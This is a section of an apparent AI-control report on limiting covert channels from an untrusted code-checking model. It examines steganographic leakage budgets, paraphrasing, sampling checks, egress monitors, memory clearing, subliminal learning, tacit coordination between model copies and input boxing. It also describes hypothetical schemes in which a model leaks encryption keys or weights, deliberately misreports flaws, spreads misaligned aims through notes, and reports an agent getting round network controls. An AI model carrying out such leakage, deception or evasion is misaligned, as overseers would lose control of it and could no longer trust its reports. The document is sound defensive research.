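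Training can also produce hidden messages that nobody asked for. *Hidden in Plain Text* used two forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to draw out steganography in language models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) cites this work as evidence that hidden collusion can emerge from badly specified rewards. A model could therefore learn to hide messages without a long-term plan.

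### Fixed lists and canonical forms

The fixed list of 16 verdicts limits the leak to 4 bits per file, however cleverly the model hides its message. Operators can also write rules for close cases, such as always preferring "probable memory error" to "send to a human reviewer" when both apply. Such a rule turns an otherwise excusable choice into an error that a reviewer could catch, though it doesn't lower the 4-bit limit. The fixed list gives engineers no explanation, so someone who reads "probable memory error" still has to search the file for the error.

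A canonical form keeps more of the answer. It gives each group of equivalent answers one standard version, as the guard did when it sorted a list of file names alphabetically. For explanations, the model could give a line number up to 1,024 (10 bits) and one of 64 types of flaw (6 bits), which a trusted program could turn into a standard sentence. These fields would hold 160,000 bits across all 10,000 files, about a thirtieth of the free-text figure. If the guard accepted them for at most 500 files, the total would fall to 8,000 bits.

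In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) tested a program that removed invisible characters, replaced look-alike letters and put data fields in a standard order. The program was part of a larger system for checking what AI agents send. Measured leakage fell to zero in all five text channels this step was designed for, and a human reader would have seen no difference in the text.

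Metere's work with images shows a limit of the approach. The order of four images can carry about 4.6 bits of information, and sorting the images by a fixed rule removes all of it. An image's average brightness can also carry information, but giving every image the same brightness would spoil the pictures, so Metere's system rounds brightness to one of eight levels. This still leaves up to 3 bits per image.

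Canonical forms remove only the differences that don't matter to the reader. They work poorly for a model that writes code repairs, because two repairs may look quite different and do the same job, and no program can decide in every case whether two pieces of code are equivalent. Standardizing the layout and variable names would help, but the model could still hide a message in its choice of method.

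### Rewording by a second model

If the operators want free text, a second model can rewrite each explanation before the guard releases it. Rewriting destroys hidden messages that depend on exact wording, including most of the undetectable kinds.

A hidden message carries much less information if it must survive editing. Rinberg and colleagues compare steganography with watermarks, which are hidden marks that show where a text came from. Even the best watermarks hold about one bit per block of text, and each block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy. A block would be about 110 tokens long at the 1.15 bits per token measured for Llama 2. An explanation could then carry four or five bits, and a whole run about 45,000. By this rough estimate, the explanations would carry about as much information as the verdicts, rather than 125 times as much.

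Rewording can't remove a message carried by the meaning, because the second model is supposed to preserve the meaning. Suppose a file has eight equally serious flaws. The untrusted model's choice of which to discuss first can carry 3 bits, and a faithful rewrite will still discuss that flaw first. Motwani and colleagues call what remains after paraphrasing semantic entropy, and consider paraphrasing insufficient because of it. The second model could discard more by dropping details or changing the order, but the engineers may need those details.

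Evidence is mixed on whether rewording removes hidden messages. According to *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, the messages that emerged in *Hidden in Plain Text* could survive paraphrasing. *NEST* mentions a 2025 experiment that trained Claude 3.7 to use paraphrased reasoning and detected no hidden reasoning. *NEST* treats this as weak evidence that the model had no hidden reasoning for paraphrasing to remove.

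Metere tested a simpler tool, a program that replaces certain word choices and grammatical forms with standard ones. In 40 trials on each of four channels, the receiver could only guess at the hidden message after the program had run. Metere argues that having a model rewrite the whole text would remove more, but did not test this because the results vary from run to run.

Motwani and colleagues report that paraphrasing often lowers performance on the task. Metere adds that rewriting causes delay, that running a second model costs money, and that the second model may follow instructions contained in the text. The operators must also trust the rewriter, which may be weaker than the code checker and could easily blur a technical detail that the explanation depends on.

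### Checking that the output matches the declared sampling

Operators can also check that each token is the one the declared model would have picked with the declared random seed. This protects against an intruder who takes over the server and replaces the random draws with a message.

The check doesn't change the output and takes fairly little compute. The trusted machine can process a finished response in a single pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating it again. In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, about 2% of tokens were still uncertain once the seed was known, because rounding differences between processors can change which token is picked when the choice is close. The check also catches ordinary software faults.

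Deciding when to raise the alarm is harder. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many responses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the original rule by raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. This flagged at least 98% of honest streams of 250 responses on each of the four models they tested, but none of the streams from an attacker who didn't know the seed. The main difficulty was hardware noise, which caused at least one mismatch in between 41% and 87% of honest responses.

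Their replacement gathers evidence over many responses and is designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. It caught every stream from the attacker without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses, and flagged no honest streams. When the attacker knew the seed, the detector missed the leak of 0.03 bits per token on one model, but on another it detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 responses.

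At 0.03 bits per token, the code checker's explanations could leak about 150,000 bits in a run. The detector might eventually detect the leak, because a run would give it 10,000 responses, 40 times as many as in the test. However, its guarantee holds only if the prompts resemble those used to calibrate it, so the operators might have to recalibrate it for each new collection of code.

None of this restrains a scheming model that chooses its own words, because the trusted machine runs the same model and reproduces the same choices. Turning off random sampling leaves an intruder no random draws to replace, but it has the same weakness, because the words would still depend on whatever the model had read.

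### An outgoing monitor with a capacity account

Metere combines several of these defences in one monitor that inspects everything an agent sends. Besides standardising the text, the monitor gives each destination an allowance of suspected hidden bits, which refills at a fixed rate. When a message contains something that could carry hidden data, such as a long string of random-looking characters, the monitor estimates the maximum number of bits it could hold and deducts them from the allowance. If the allowance is used up, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

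Metere tested the text defences with working programs that hid random bits and tried to recover them, using 20 trials for each channel and setting. Leakage fell by an average of 60.2% with the default settings and by 100% with every defence switched on. The default is weaker because some defences would also damage legitimate messages, such as a formatted table or a long block of code, so at first these defences only record what they would have changed. In the tests, they flagged every message on the channels they left open.

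The timing channel had to be handled separately. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of it open, and it closed only when messages were released at a constant rate. The constant rate delays every message, which matters for a conversation but hardly at all for a batch of code checks.

The 100% figure applies to the hiding methods that Metere built, and a scheming model could use a different one. The account also depends on the monitor recognising something suspicious. A sender might give up very little by hiding a message in fluent prose, and the published tests don't cover messages carried by the meaning of the text.

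A stricter method would count all text toward the limit, suspicious or not. Redwood Research's compression experiment suggests that a weaker model could compress ordinary text to about one bit per token, so a 500-token explanation would contain about 500 bits. If the operators allowed the explanations as many bits as the verdicts, 40,000 per run, they could release 80 explanations. They could choose which files to release explanations for themselves, perhaps the ones that engineers have already decided to repair, and let cleared staff read the other explanations inside the sealed network.

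Even the strictest account of leaked bits can't reach zero because, as Metere points out, an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send anything. The code checker could do this by returning a malformed batch, which the guard would discard. At one bit per run, leaking a 256-bit key would take 256 runs, and operators who investigated every discarded batch would have many chances to notice.

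## Clearing memory between calls, and coordination without messages

To leak an encryption key one bit at a time, a model has to send a different bit in each run. If it could leave itself notes, it could easily keep track of which bit comes next. Without memory, it would have to work that out from something in its input, such as the date or a run number. Removing persistent state therefore makes a slow leak much harder to organise, although copies of a model can still act alike without exchanging anything.

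### What survives a call

A language model with fixed weights doesn't remember anything from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that every message a user sends in Claude Code, its programming tool, starts a new request. The conversation seems continuous because the surrounding software stores it and sends it again. Anything that persists is therefore in that software or in something the model wrote, where operators can look for it.

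| What persists | How to clear or restrict it | How to test the result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory files | Delete them after each call, or let the model read but not write them | Compare checksums from before and after the call |
| Conversation summaries | Start each call from a fixed text, or let a trusted program pass on a few fixed fields | Compare the next call's full input with the approved text |
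| Work products, such as code and reports | Move them to a store that later calls cannot read, or pass them through a guard | Try to open them from inside a new call |
| Caches | Turn them off, or give each call its own | Time requests with and without an earlier call |
| Tickets (records of tasks and bugs) | Let staff or a trusted program write them from fixed fields | Plant a marker in one call's output and search later inputs for it |
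| Outputs kept for training | Keep them out of the training data and record where each one went | Search the training data for the same kind of marker |

The simplest way to clear several of these at once is to run each call on a fresh virtual machine, built from a fixed image, and destroy the machine afterwards. This clears local files and caches, but not anything the call sent elsewhere, such as a ticket.

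A marker is a harmless random string that would not appear anywhere by chance. If operators put one in an earlier call and it turns up in a later call's input, information can pass between the two. Its absence rules out only word-for-word copying, because a summary could leave out the marker and keep the message. The noninterference test, in which operators replay a later call with and without the earlier one, can also catch changes in wording or timing.

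Work products are the hardest to clear because they are often the reason for running the model. If one call repairs a program and the next tests it, the second call must read what the first one wrote. A guard can remove comments and standardise the layout, but it has to keep the code itself.

### Checking a cache

A prompt cache stores the model's intermediate calculations for recent inputs, so that new inputs with the same opening words run faster. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, developed a statistical test for such caches. They sent a service a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then timed its response to a second prompt that shared the first 95%. For comparison, they also timed responses to entirely new prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind, tested whether the two sets came from the same distribution, and reported a cache only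 if the chance of a false alarm was below one in 100 million.

In September and October 2024, researchers tested 17 companies that sell access to models and found caching at eight. At seven of these, customers in different organisations shared a cache, so one customer could in principle learn from response times what another had recently sent. At least five companies made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

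Operators can run the same test with two calls instead of two customers. Gu and colleagues note that reusing cached calculations doesn't change what the model writes, so a model without a clock might never detect the cache, but anyone outside who can time the responses still could.

Anthropic leaves caching off for ordinary requests unless the customer asks for it, but keeps it on for the agents it manages. Its usage records show when a request reads or writes the cache. An entry lasts five minutes by default, or an hour at extra cost. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* describes how to have caching disabled for a whole project, after which Google rejects requests that try to use it. It also explains that each use of an entry restarts the five minutes. Waiting five minutes between calls therefore won't clear an entry that other calls keep using.

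### A one-way chain of calls

Some tasks take several steps, and clearing all memory between steps would make them impossible. In a one-way chain, later calls can read approved results from earlier ones, but no information flows back to earlier calls or across to parallel ones.

In the code-checking example, a first call could screen all 10,000 files and pick 500 for closer study. Separate calls could then each examine one of the 500, and a last call could rank the findings. If the operators shut down and wipe the first machine before the second stage begins, no part of the first call remains to receive a reply. This keeps information flowing one way without a diode, although the machines in the middle stage still have to be isolated from one another.

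The guard between stages should pass on only what the next stage needs. The full table of verdicts can carry 40,000 bits, while an alphabetical list of exactly 500 file names can carry about 2,860. If each stage reads only what the previous stage released, the link with the smallest capacity limits how much the last stage can learn about anything that only the first call saw.

Staff can accidentally send information backwards through the chain if they rerun the first stage in response to something the last stage reported. They may have good reasons to do this, but they should count the choice of which files to rerun as a return message.

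Eric Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* gives a broader argument for arrangements of this kind. Drexler lists conditions that help AI systems collude, including free communication, shared histories, and repeated decisions in which each system can see what the others did. Limited communication, one-off decisions, and many different systems that can expose one another make collusion harder. He points out that applying a fixed model to a series of separate problems already gives "history-blind, single-move decisions".

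A chain made of copies of one model meets only some of Drexler's conditions. The copies communicate little and remember nothing, but they are as similar as systems can be, and he argues that similarity makes collusion easier. His argument is also theoretical, and it depends mostly on using varied systems with opposing tasks.

### Training as a slow return channel

If operators train the next version of the model on the code checker's outputs, information moves from those outputs into every later call. This return channel is slow because nothing arrives until the next round of training, but destroying the machines doesn't close it, and filtering the data may not either.

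Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, for example, and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format. They then train a "student", which starts as the same model without the owl instruction, on those answers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says "owl".

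The size of the effect depends on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. When they trained all of a student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they trained only a rank-1 adapter, a very small add-on to the weights, it did so 87% of the time.

This is an extremely inefficient way to send a chosen message. Picking one animal out of 16 conveys 4 bits, and the teacher used tens of thousands of lists to do it. But a trait can affect everything the student does, so the number of bits is a poor measure of its importance. Students can pick up skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was better at counting letters in words wrote answers to ordinary instructions, and a student trained on those answers also became better at counting letters.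 In one version of the experiment, the student's accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%.

A model can influence training even if it writes none of the data. Feng and colleagues also studied a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. For a prompt p, with preferred response r⁺ and rejected response r⁻, it calculates

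w = [log π(r⁺|p,s) − log π(r⁻|p,s)] − [log π(r⁺|p) − log π(r⁻|p)],

where π is the probability that the teacher gives a response and s is the instruction that creates the bias. A high score means that the instruction makes the teacher lean further towards the preferred response. Researchers keep the highest-scoring examples, train a student on them, and find that the student can acquire the bias.

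This matters for the code checker, which also only sorts. If the operators used its "no flaw found" verdicts to choose which files to train a new model on, its choices could shape that model. Feng and colleagues tested selected pairs of responses rather than selected source files, so we don't know how strong the effect would be.

### When subliminal learning fails

In June, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was fragile. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small add-on to a model, and its rank sets how many directions the weights can move in. They found that the trait passed on best at middle ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. Whether the trait appeared also depended on the opening instructions. They trained one student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with instructions that called the student ChatGPT.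 Up to 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves when the test used the same instructions, but only 0.9% did when the instructions called it Qwen, which was lower than before training.

Feng and colleagues overturned part of this in November. The best learning rate (the size of each training step) differs by rank, and once they tuned it for each one, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. They also found that common ways of keeping a model close to its starting point strengthened transfer, as did adding more distinct examples, but not repeating the same ones. Training all the weights still transferred little at the scale they tested, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer from it in a small model. Operators therefore can't rely on training all the weights to prevent transfer.

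Researchers also disagree about how similar the two models have to be. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same weights, because a pattern in the data can only lead the student to the trait through the same internal structures that produced the pattern. Tang and colleagues tested this by training many pairs of small models that differed in some way. They compared each student with others that had learned from an unbiased teacher, and counted how often it preferred its own teacher's favorite animal more strongly than all of them did.

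| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every comparison student | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can happen between unrelated models, but it is usually far weaker. *Beyond Owls* found none when the student came from another company's model family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that two versions of one model, trained for different purposes, still partly shared the signal. A successor built on the same base as the untrusted model should worry operators most.

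The signal seems to be in small statistical details. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier work traced it to the few positions in a text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and that leaving those positions out of training removed most of the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of small models and 5% to 36% in another. Shuffling an untrusted model's outputs also preserves these frequencies, so it would not reliably make the outputs safe to train on.

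Storing the model's probabilities along with its answers would make things worse. In a common form of training, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that, with this method, reusing a few hundred different texts produced about 90% as much transfer as using 20,000.

Asking the new model a few questions isn't enough to test it for inherited traits. Feng and colleagues found that many students, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, answered "Qwen", their own name, yet kept mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in stories. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a trait related to the teacher's more strongly than the teacher's trait itself. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a way to look for inherited traits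 without knowing them beforehand, but its guarantee holds only if the trait passes on consistently across datasets and isn't needed for the skill being taught. A code checker's habit of overlooking certain flaws might fail the second condition, because the habit would be part of how it checks code.

The safest policy is not to train on an untrusted model's outputs or use them to select training data. If operators need to use the outputs for training, they can start from an unrelated base model and discard the stored probabilities. They should also keep the old version for comparison.

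### How copies agree without communicating

Suppose two people have to meet in Paris tomorrow but can't contact each other. Many would go to the Eiffel Tower, because each would expect the other to think of it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. Copies of a model don't need to guess how the other would think, because two copies that receive the same input and choose without randomness will give the same answer.

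When some randomness remains, the chance that two copies agree is

A = Σ p(r)²,

where p(r) is the probability that the model gives answer r. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this agreement rate for 16 models and 301 people. They asked 12 open questions, such as "name a city" or "name a colour", and gave each model every question 50 times with no shared memory. Some instructions asked only for a valid answer. Others rewarded the model for matching, or for differing from, an answer that it could not see.

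| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Give the same answer as the other | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Give a different answer from the other | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models changed their answers when they were trying to match, rather than only repeating their habits. They chose the number 1 only 5.8% of the time when they had no reason to match, but 78.8% of the time when they were trying to. In their written reasoning, they often discussed which answer would stand out to the other player.

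Models were much worse at giving a different answer from their copy when told to. Google's Gemma 3 still gave the same answer 93% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 11% of the time. Models that reason step by step did better than models that don't.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that economists had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement on a scale where random choice would score about 1. When asked to coordinate on the Amsterdam questions, people scored 1.85, Meta's Llama models 2.24 and Alibaba's Qwen models 1.92. A mixed group of models did worse than people on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer often depended on local culture. Models from the same family agreed more than models from different families.

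Longer reasoning did not improve coordination in that study. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled it.

Both studies mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may coordinate better. The questions were also harmless, and in most cases the models were told they were playing a coordination game. The results show that models can coordinate their choices, but don't measure how often they would do so to deceive an operator.

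### What copies cannot share

Without messages, copies can share a policy, but they can't pass on what only one of them has seen. To see why, suppose call A reads a secret, S, and call B doesn't. B's output depends only on the model's weights W, its own input X and its random draws R:

Y = f(W, X, R).

If the weights were fixed before A read the secret S, and B's input and random draws are independent of S, then B's output Y is also independent of S. The mutual information between S and Y is therefore zero, however capable the model is and however well the two copies can predict each other.

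So if one copy finds an encryption key in a source file, it can't tell the others. It also can't warn them that operators have changed the monitoring or report that an attempted leak worked. But if every copy sees the same cue, they can all respond to it without communicating. For example, a model could have a standing policy of returning "no flaw found" for a certain kind of flaw, and every copy would follow it.

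This policy would make a second review by the same model useless. Two independent reviewers that each miss 10% of flaws would both miss only 1%, but a second reviewer that is a copy and deliberately lets the same flaws through would leave the miss rate at 10%.

A shared policy can also make a narrow channel more useful. An outside copy of the model that reads the verdicts may not need to be told what kind of secret they would reveal or how to interpret them. Schroeder de Witt points out that this agreement uses none of the channel's capacity. Models can also develop new conventions through feedback. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models developed a private convention from one bit of feedback per round.

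### Making coordination harder

The most effective measure in Ballestero and colleagues' experiments was pairing a model with a different one instead of a copy, which lowered agreement from 72% to 53% when the models tried to match. The operators of the code checker could therefore have another company's model review a sample of the checker's verdicts, provided that both models are good enough at the task.

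Operators can also change what each copy sees by shuffling the files for each call, varying the wording of the instructions, and removing dates and names that don't affect the task. Shuffling is especially useful against a policy of choosing whatever comes first. It doesn't help if the cue is in the source code, because every copy has to read the code to do its job.

Adding randomness to the model's choices has a smaller effect. At the lowest randomness settings, agreement rose in every version of Ballestero and colleagues' test. At the highest settings it fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. When they asked each model to write a long list of answers and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time, less than half the rate when the models simply tried to differ. An untrusted model might not follow such an instruction honestly, so trusted software should make any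 random choice that matters. Giving each copy a different made-up identity brought the models' answers closer to people's, but the models were still much worse than people at differing.

Varying the input can also help a schemer if the variations follow a pattern. Suppose copies are trying to leak different parts of a terabyte of weights. If each call has a run number, each copy can use its number to choose a part, and 200 million runs are enough. If the copies can only choose parts at random, they will repeat one another. The expected number of runs needed to collect all N parts is roughly

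N(ln N + 0.58),

which comes to about 3.9 billion, almost 20 times as many. Operators shouldn't count on the whole of that factor, because a well-designed code could recover most of it. But they lose nothing by replacing run numbers with random labels and keeping the true order in a log that the model can't read.

Random labels would be even more effective against the leak of one bit per run, because the receiver can't tell where a bit belongs in the key unless it and the model both know which bit that run is supposed to leak.

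### Aims that spread through memory

Besides helping a model pursue an aim it already has, memory might spread an aim that was rare to begin with. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a model that behaves well in most calls but occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. In one of those calls, it writes a note about its objection in a memory store that people can't read. In later calls, the model reads the note, takes up the concern and adds more notes. Eventually the concern becomes strong enough that the model tries to take power over the developer.

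The article argues that dangerous aims are especially likely to spread this way. An aim of gaining long-term influence gives a call a reason to influence later calls, while an aim that ends with the current task doesn't. Tests before release could easily miss the problem, because the aim would still be rare and researchers couldn't recreate months of accumulated notes.

Deleting notes sooner can help stop an idea from spreading, even when nobody knows what to look for. Suppose 200 later calls read each note before it expires, and 1% of those calls write a similar note. Each note then leads to two more on average, and the idea spreads. If operators delete each note after 50 readings, it leads to half a note on average, and the idea usually dies out. Real memories would not behave as regularly as this example.

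Redwood Research suggests several other measures:

- keeping separate memory stores, so that an idea can't reach every call;
- running some calls with no memory at all;
- storing memories as readable text and checking whether any note is being cited unusually often;
- using a second copy of the model as a monitor, without access to the memories.

Each has a weakness. A monitor without the memories may not understand what it is looking at, and readable text can contain a hidden message. Operators could also ask the model itself to look for troubling notes, but a model that agreed with a note might not report it.

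Redwood Research calls the risk speculative because nobody has seen a clear example of it. On OpenAI's unauthorised message board, methods spread from agent to agent, but the agents were still trying to pass their tests. The article also assumes that the model starts out mostly well behaved, so that deleting its memories returns it to a safe state. Operators can't assume this about an untrusted model. Clearing its memory removes what it has picked up since release but leaves any aim it acquired in training.

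### What continual learning would change

In continual learning, a model keeps learning while people use it. Some designs store what it learns as text, which operators can read, measure in bits and delete. Others change the weights, for example by training the model every few days on recent work. Changes to the weights are much harder to inspect, and they spread to every copy that receives the new weights.

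Training the model on work from its own calls would remove the limit on what copies can share. The argument that call B can't know a secret that call A read assumes that the weights stay fixed after A reads it. If A's work helps train tomorrow's weights, B's output tomorrow can depend on the secret, even though the two calls never exchanged a message. This training would also make earlier safety tests less informative, since the model in use would no longer be the one researchers tested.

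Only some forms of continual learning would give the model a usable memory. Redwood Research notes that when a model is trained on people's ratings of its answers, people decide what to reinforce. To pass on a particular fact, the model would have to manipulate its training, perhaps in coordination with other copies, and might still fail. Training directly on the model's past conversations and code would make passing on facts much easier.

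Operators could keep some of the benefit by collecting updates and applying them only at set times, after testing the new version and saving the old one in case they need to restore it. For the code checker, they could freeze the weights until the current bit budget runs out. When they update the model, the inventory of paths should include a path from every call that contributed to the training data to every call that uses the new weights.

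## Withholding feedback from the model

Freezing the weights and clearing memory stop a model from learning in one call what happened to its output from another. Within a single call, the model may still see the results of its own actions, such as the error message from a command it ran or whether a request it sent gets a reply. Operators can block this feedback with one-way hardware, or by collecting all of the model's output before anyone responds to it.

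### What results are good for

A model that sees results can correct its mistakes. If it never sees an error message, it has to get everything right on the first attempt, which rarely happens with code or attacks on computer systems.

Seeing results also helps a model probe defences. Suppose the operators of the code checker re-examine the same 500 of the 10,000 files after every run. If the model could find out which false verdicts they noticed, it could learn over several runs which files were safe to misreport. Without that feedback, each false verdict has a 5% chance of landing on a file they check. A model that misreported 100 files at random would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding detection entirely, but one that needed only a single false verdict would still succeed 95% of the time.

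Models also change their plans in response to results. In the OpenAI incident, an agent turned to the package repository after network controls blocked its first route. If it had never learned of the block, it would have had to try several routes without knowing whether any had worked.

A model can get around this restriction if its output is a program. The program can read error messages wherever it runs and adjust what it does, even though the model that wrote it gets no feedback. The code checker can't do this because its 16 verdicts aren't programs.

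### Touchette and Lloyd's theorem

An open-loop controller acts without measuring the system it controls, like a washing machine that runs for a fixed time however dirty the clothes are. A closed-loop controller measures the system and responds, like a thermostat. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much the measurements can help.

They measure control by the fall in entropy. If a system could be in many states and the controller brings it into one, the uncertainty about it has fallen. Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards, and C the action the controller chooses. The reduction is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), and the theorem is

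ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction the controller can achieve without observing the system, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the controller. Each bit the controller learns therefore allows at most one extra bit of reduction. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* requires ΔH_open to be the largest reduction over all starting distributions, because learning about the system changes the distribution the controller starts from.

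The proof treats the controller and everything else that affects the system as one surrounding, B. Together they form a closed system, whose total entropy stays the same:

H(X) + H(B) − I(X;B) = H(X′) + H(B′) − I(X′;B′).

Rearranging gives

ΔH = [H(B′) − H(B)] − I(X′;B′) + I(X;B).

For an open-loop controller, the last term is zero, so the other terms can contribute at most ΔH_open. Any contribution beyond that has to come from the information the controller had about the system when it acted.

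### A controller with three switches

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a controller that can either flip a single bit or leave it alone. The same reasoning works for a controller that can flip any of three switches and is trying to turn them all off. If all eight on-off combinations are equally likely, the uncertainty about the switches is 3 bits.

If it sees nothing, flipping switches only turns the eight combinations into one another. They remain equally likely, so ΔH_open is zero and 3 bits of uncertainty are left. If it sees k of the switches, it can turn those off, which leaves

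H(X′) = 3 − k.

| Bits learned | Uncertainty left | Combinations still possible | Chance that all three are off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 bits | 8 | 1 in 8 |
| 1 | 2 bits | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 0 bits | 1 | Certain |

The bits can also describe the switches as a group. A controller that learns only whether an odd number of switches are on can flip one of them if so. The number that are on is then always even, which leaves four combinations, or 2 bits.

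Feedback matters more when the system keeps changing. Touchette and Lloyd apply the theorem to chaotic systems, in which small errors grow. If the uncertainty doubles at every step, a controller needs at least one new bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. A controller that starts with ten bits and receives no more has lost their benefit after ten steps. Withholding feedback should therefore hinder a long plan in a changing environment far more than a single quick action.

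The theorem covers only one action, so it is hard to apply to an agent that takes hundreds. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the multi-step version as very weak. That version guarantees only that some strategy stays within the sum of the bits learned at each step. Other strategies may exceed the sum because it ignores what earlier measurements contribute to later actions. Operators therefore can't add up the feedback from a long run and treat the total as a limit on what the agent can control.

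### What the theorem does not limit

I(X;C) includes all the information the controller has about the system, even what it had before the call began. An untrusted model has learned a great deal from its training data, and its prompt may contain the source code of the system it would attack. If the training data had included the positions of two of the three switches, the model would have only 1 bit of uncertainty left, even with no feedback. Withholding feedback is most useful for protecting facts that are newer than the training data and absent from the prompt, such as a randomly generated password or the choice of which files to check this week. Operators can renew that protection by changing those facts often.

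The theorem also doesn't limit harm that needs no precise aim. Suppose the controller has a reset button that turns off all three switches whatever their positions. Pressing it removes all 3 bits of uncertainty, even if the controller has no information about the switches. Touchette and Lloyd note that a controller doesn't need information when it can force many states into one. Deleting a file works the same way, because it doesn't require knowing what is in the file. Other damage, such as scrambling a database, increases uncertainty, and the theorem doesn't restrict that at all.

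### Boxing a superintelligence with information theory

Boxing an AI means isolating it so that it can affect the world only through a few controlled channels. A proposal called input boxing uses the theorem to seek a guarantee that would hold even for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It assumes that the AI can draw every valid conclusion from what it knows. The AI then has two sources of information, its initial knowledge, K, and whatever it receives later. If i(t) is the rate at which information arrives and o(t) the rate at which the AI uses it up, the information available at time T is

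I(T) = K + ∫₀ᵀ [i(t) − o(t)] dt.

If escaping takes at least I_X bits of information about the outside world, an AI with less than that can't escape, however intelligent it is.

K is already enormous for a model trained on much of the internet, so the guarantee would apply only to a model trained on very little. Subtracting o(t) is also doubtful, since a password still works after someone has used it. Nobody knows I_X either, and the amount of information a model has doesn't determine what it can do with it, since a four-digit code might open a locked door that a gigabyte of astronomical data won't.

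Critics give a related counterexample in which a short password unlocks a long message, so an AI that observes only a few bits gains much more information. Defenders of input boxing reply that the password helps only if the AI can then read the message, which the box would also prevent. This reply holds when the message is outside the box, but not when the model already has a plan in its weights and needs only a short signal to choose when to use it.

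An older critique, *failures of throttling logical information*, considers an AI that should invent a cure for cancer without manipulating its operators into accepting a worthless one. Limiting the AI's information is meant to limit how accurately it can model the operators. But medical research requires a detailed understanding of people, some of which would also help with manipulation. Schroeder de Witt's warning that a small leak can still do great harm applies here too.

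### The counterfactual oracle

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle maximises its reward and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, giving it the highest possible reward. They look for rules under which the oracle would gain nothing by giving that answer.

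Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. The operators ask about a quantity, F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle gives an answer, o.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, E, and give it a small probability.
3. If there is an erasure, an automated system stores the answer, waits for the true value of F and scores the oracle.
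4. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. One suitable score is −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The oracle therefore does best by reporting E(F | E), the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer earns nothing, because by the time it reaches anyone the reward is already fixed at zero.

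Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people saw the network predict 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for those people saw.

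That gap leads to the main objection to the design. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that once someone reads the oracle's answer, the assumption that nobody would read it is false, so the oracle has described the wrong world. One reply is to ask the oracle only about things its answer can't change. The code checker would meet this condition, because a software flaw exists whether or not anyone reads the verdict.

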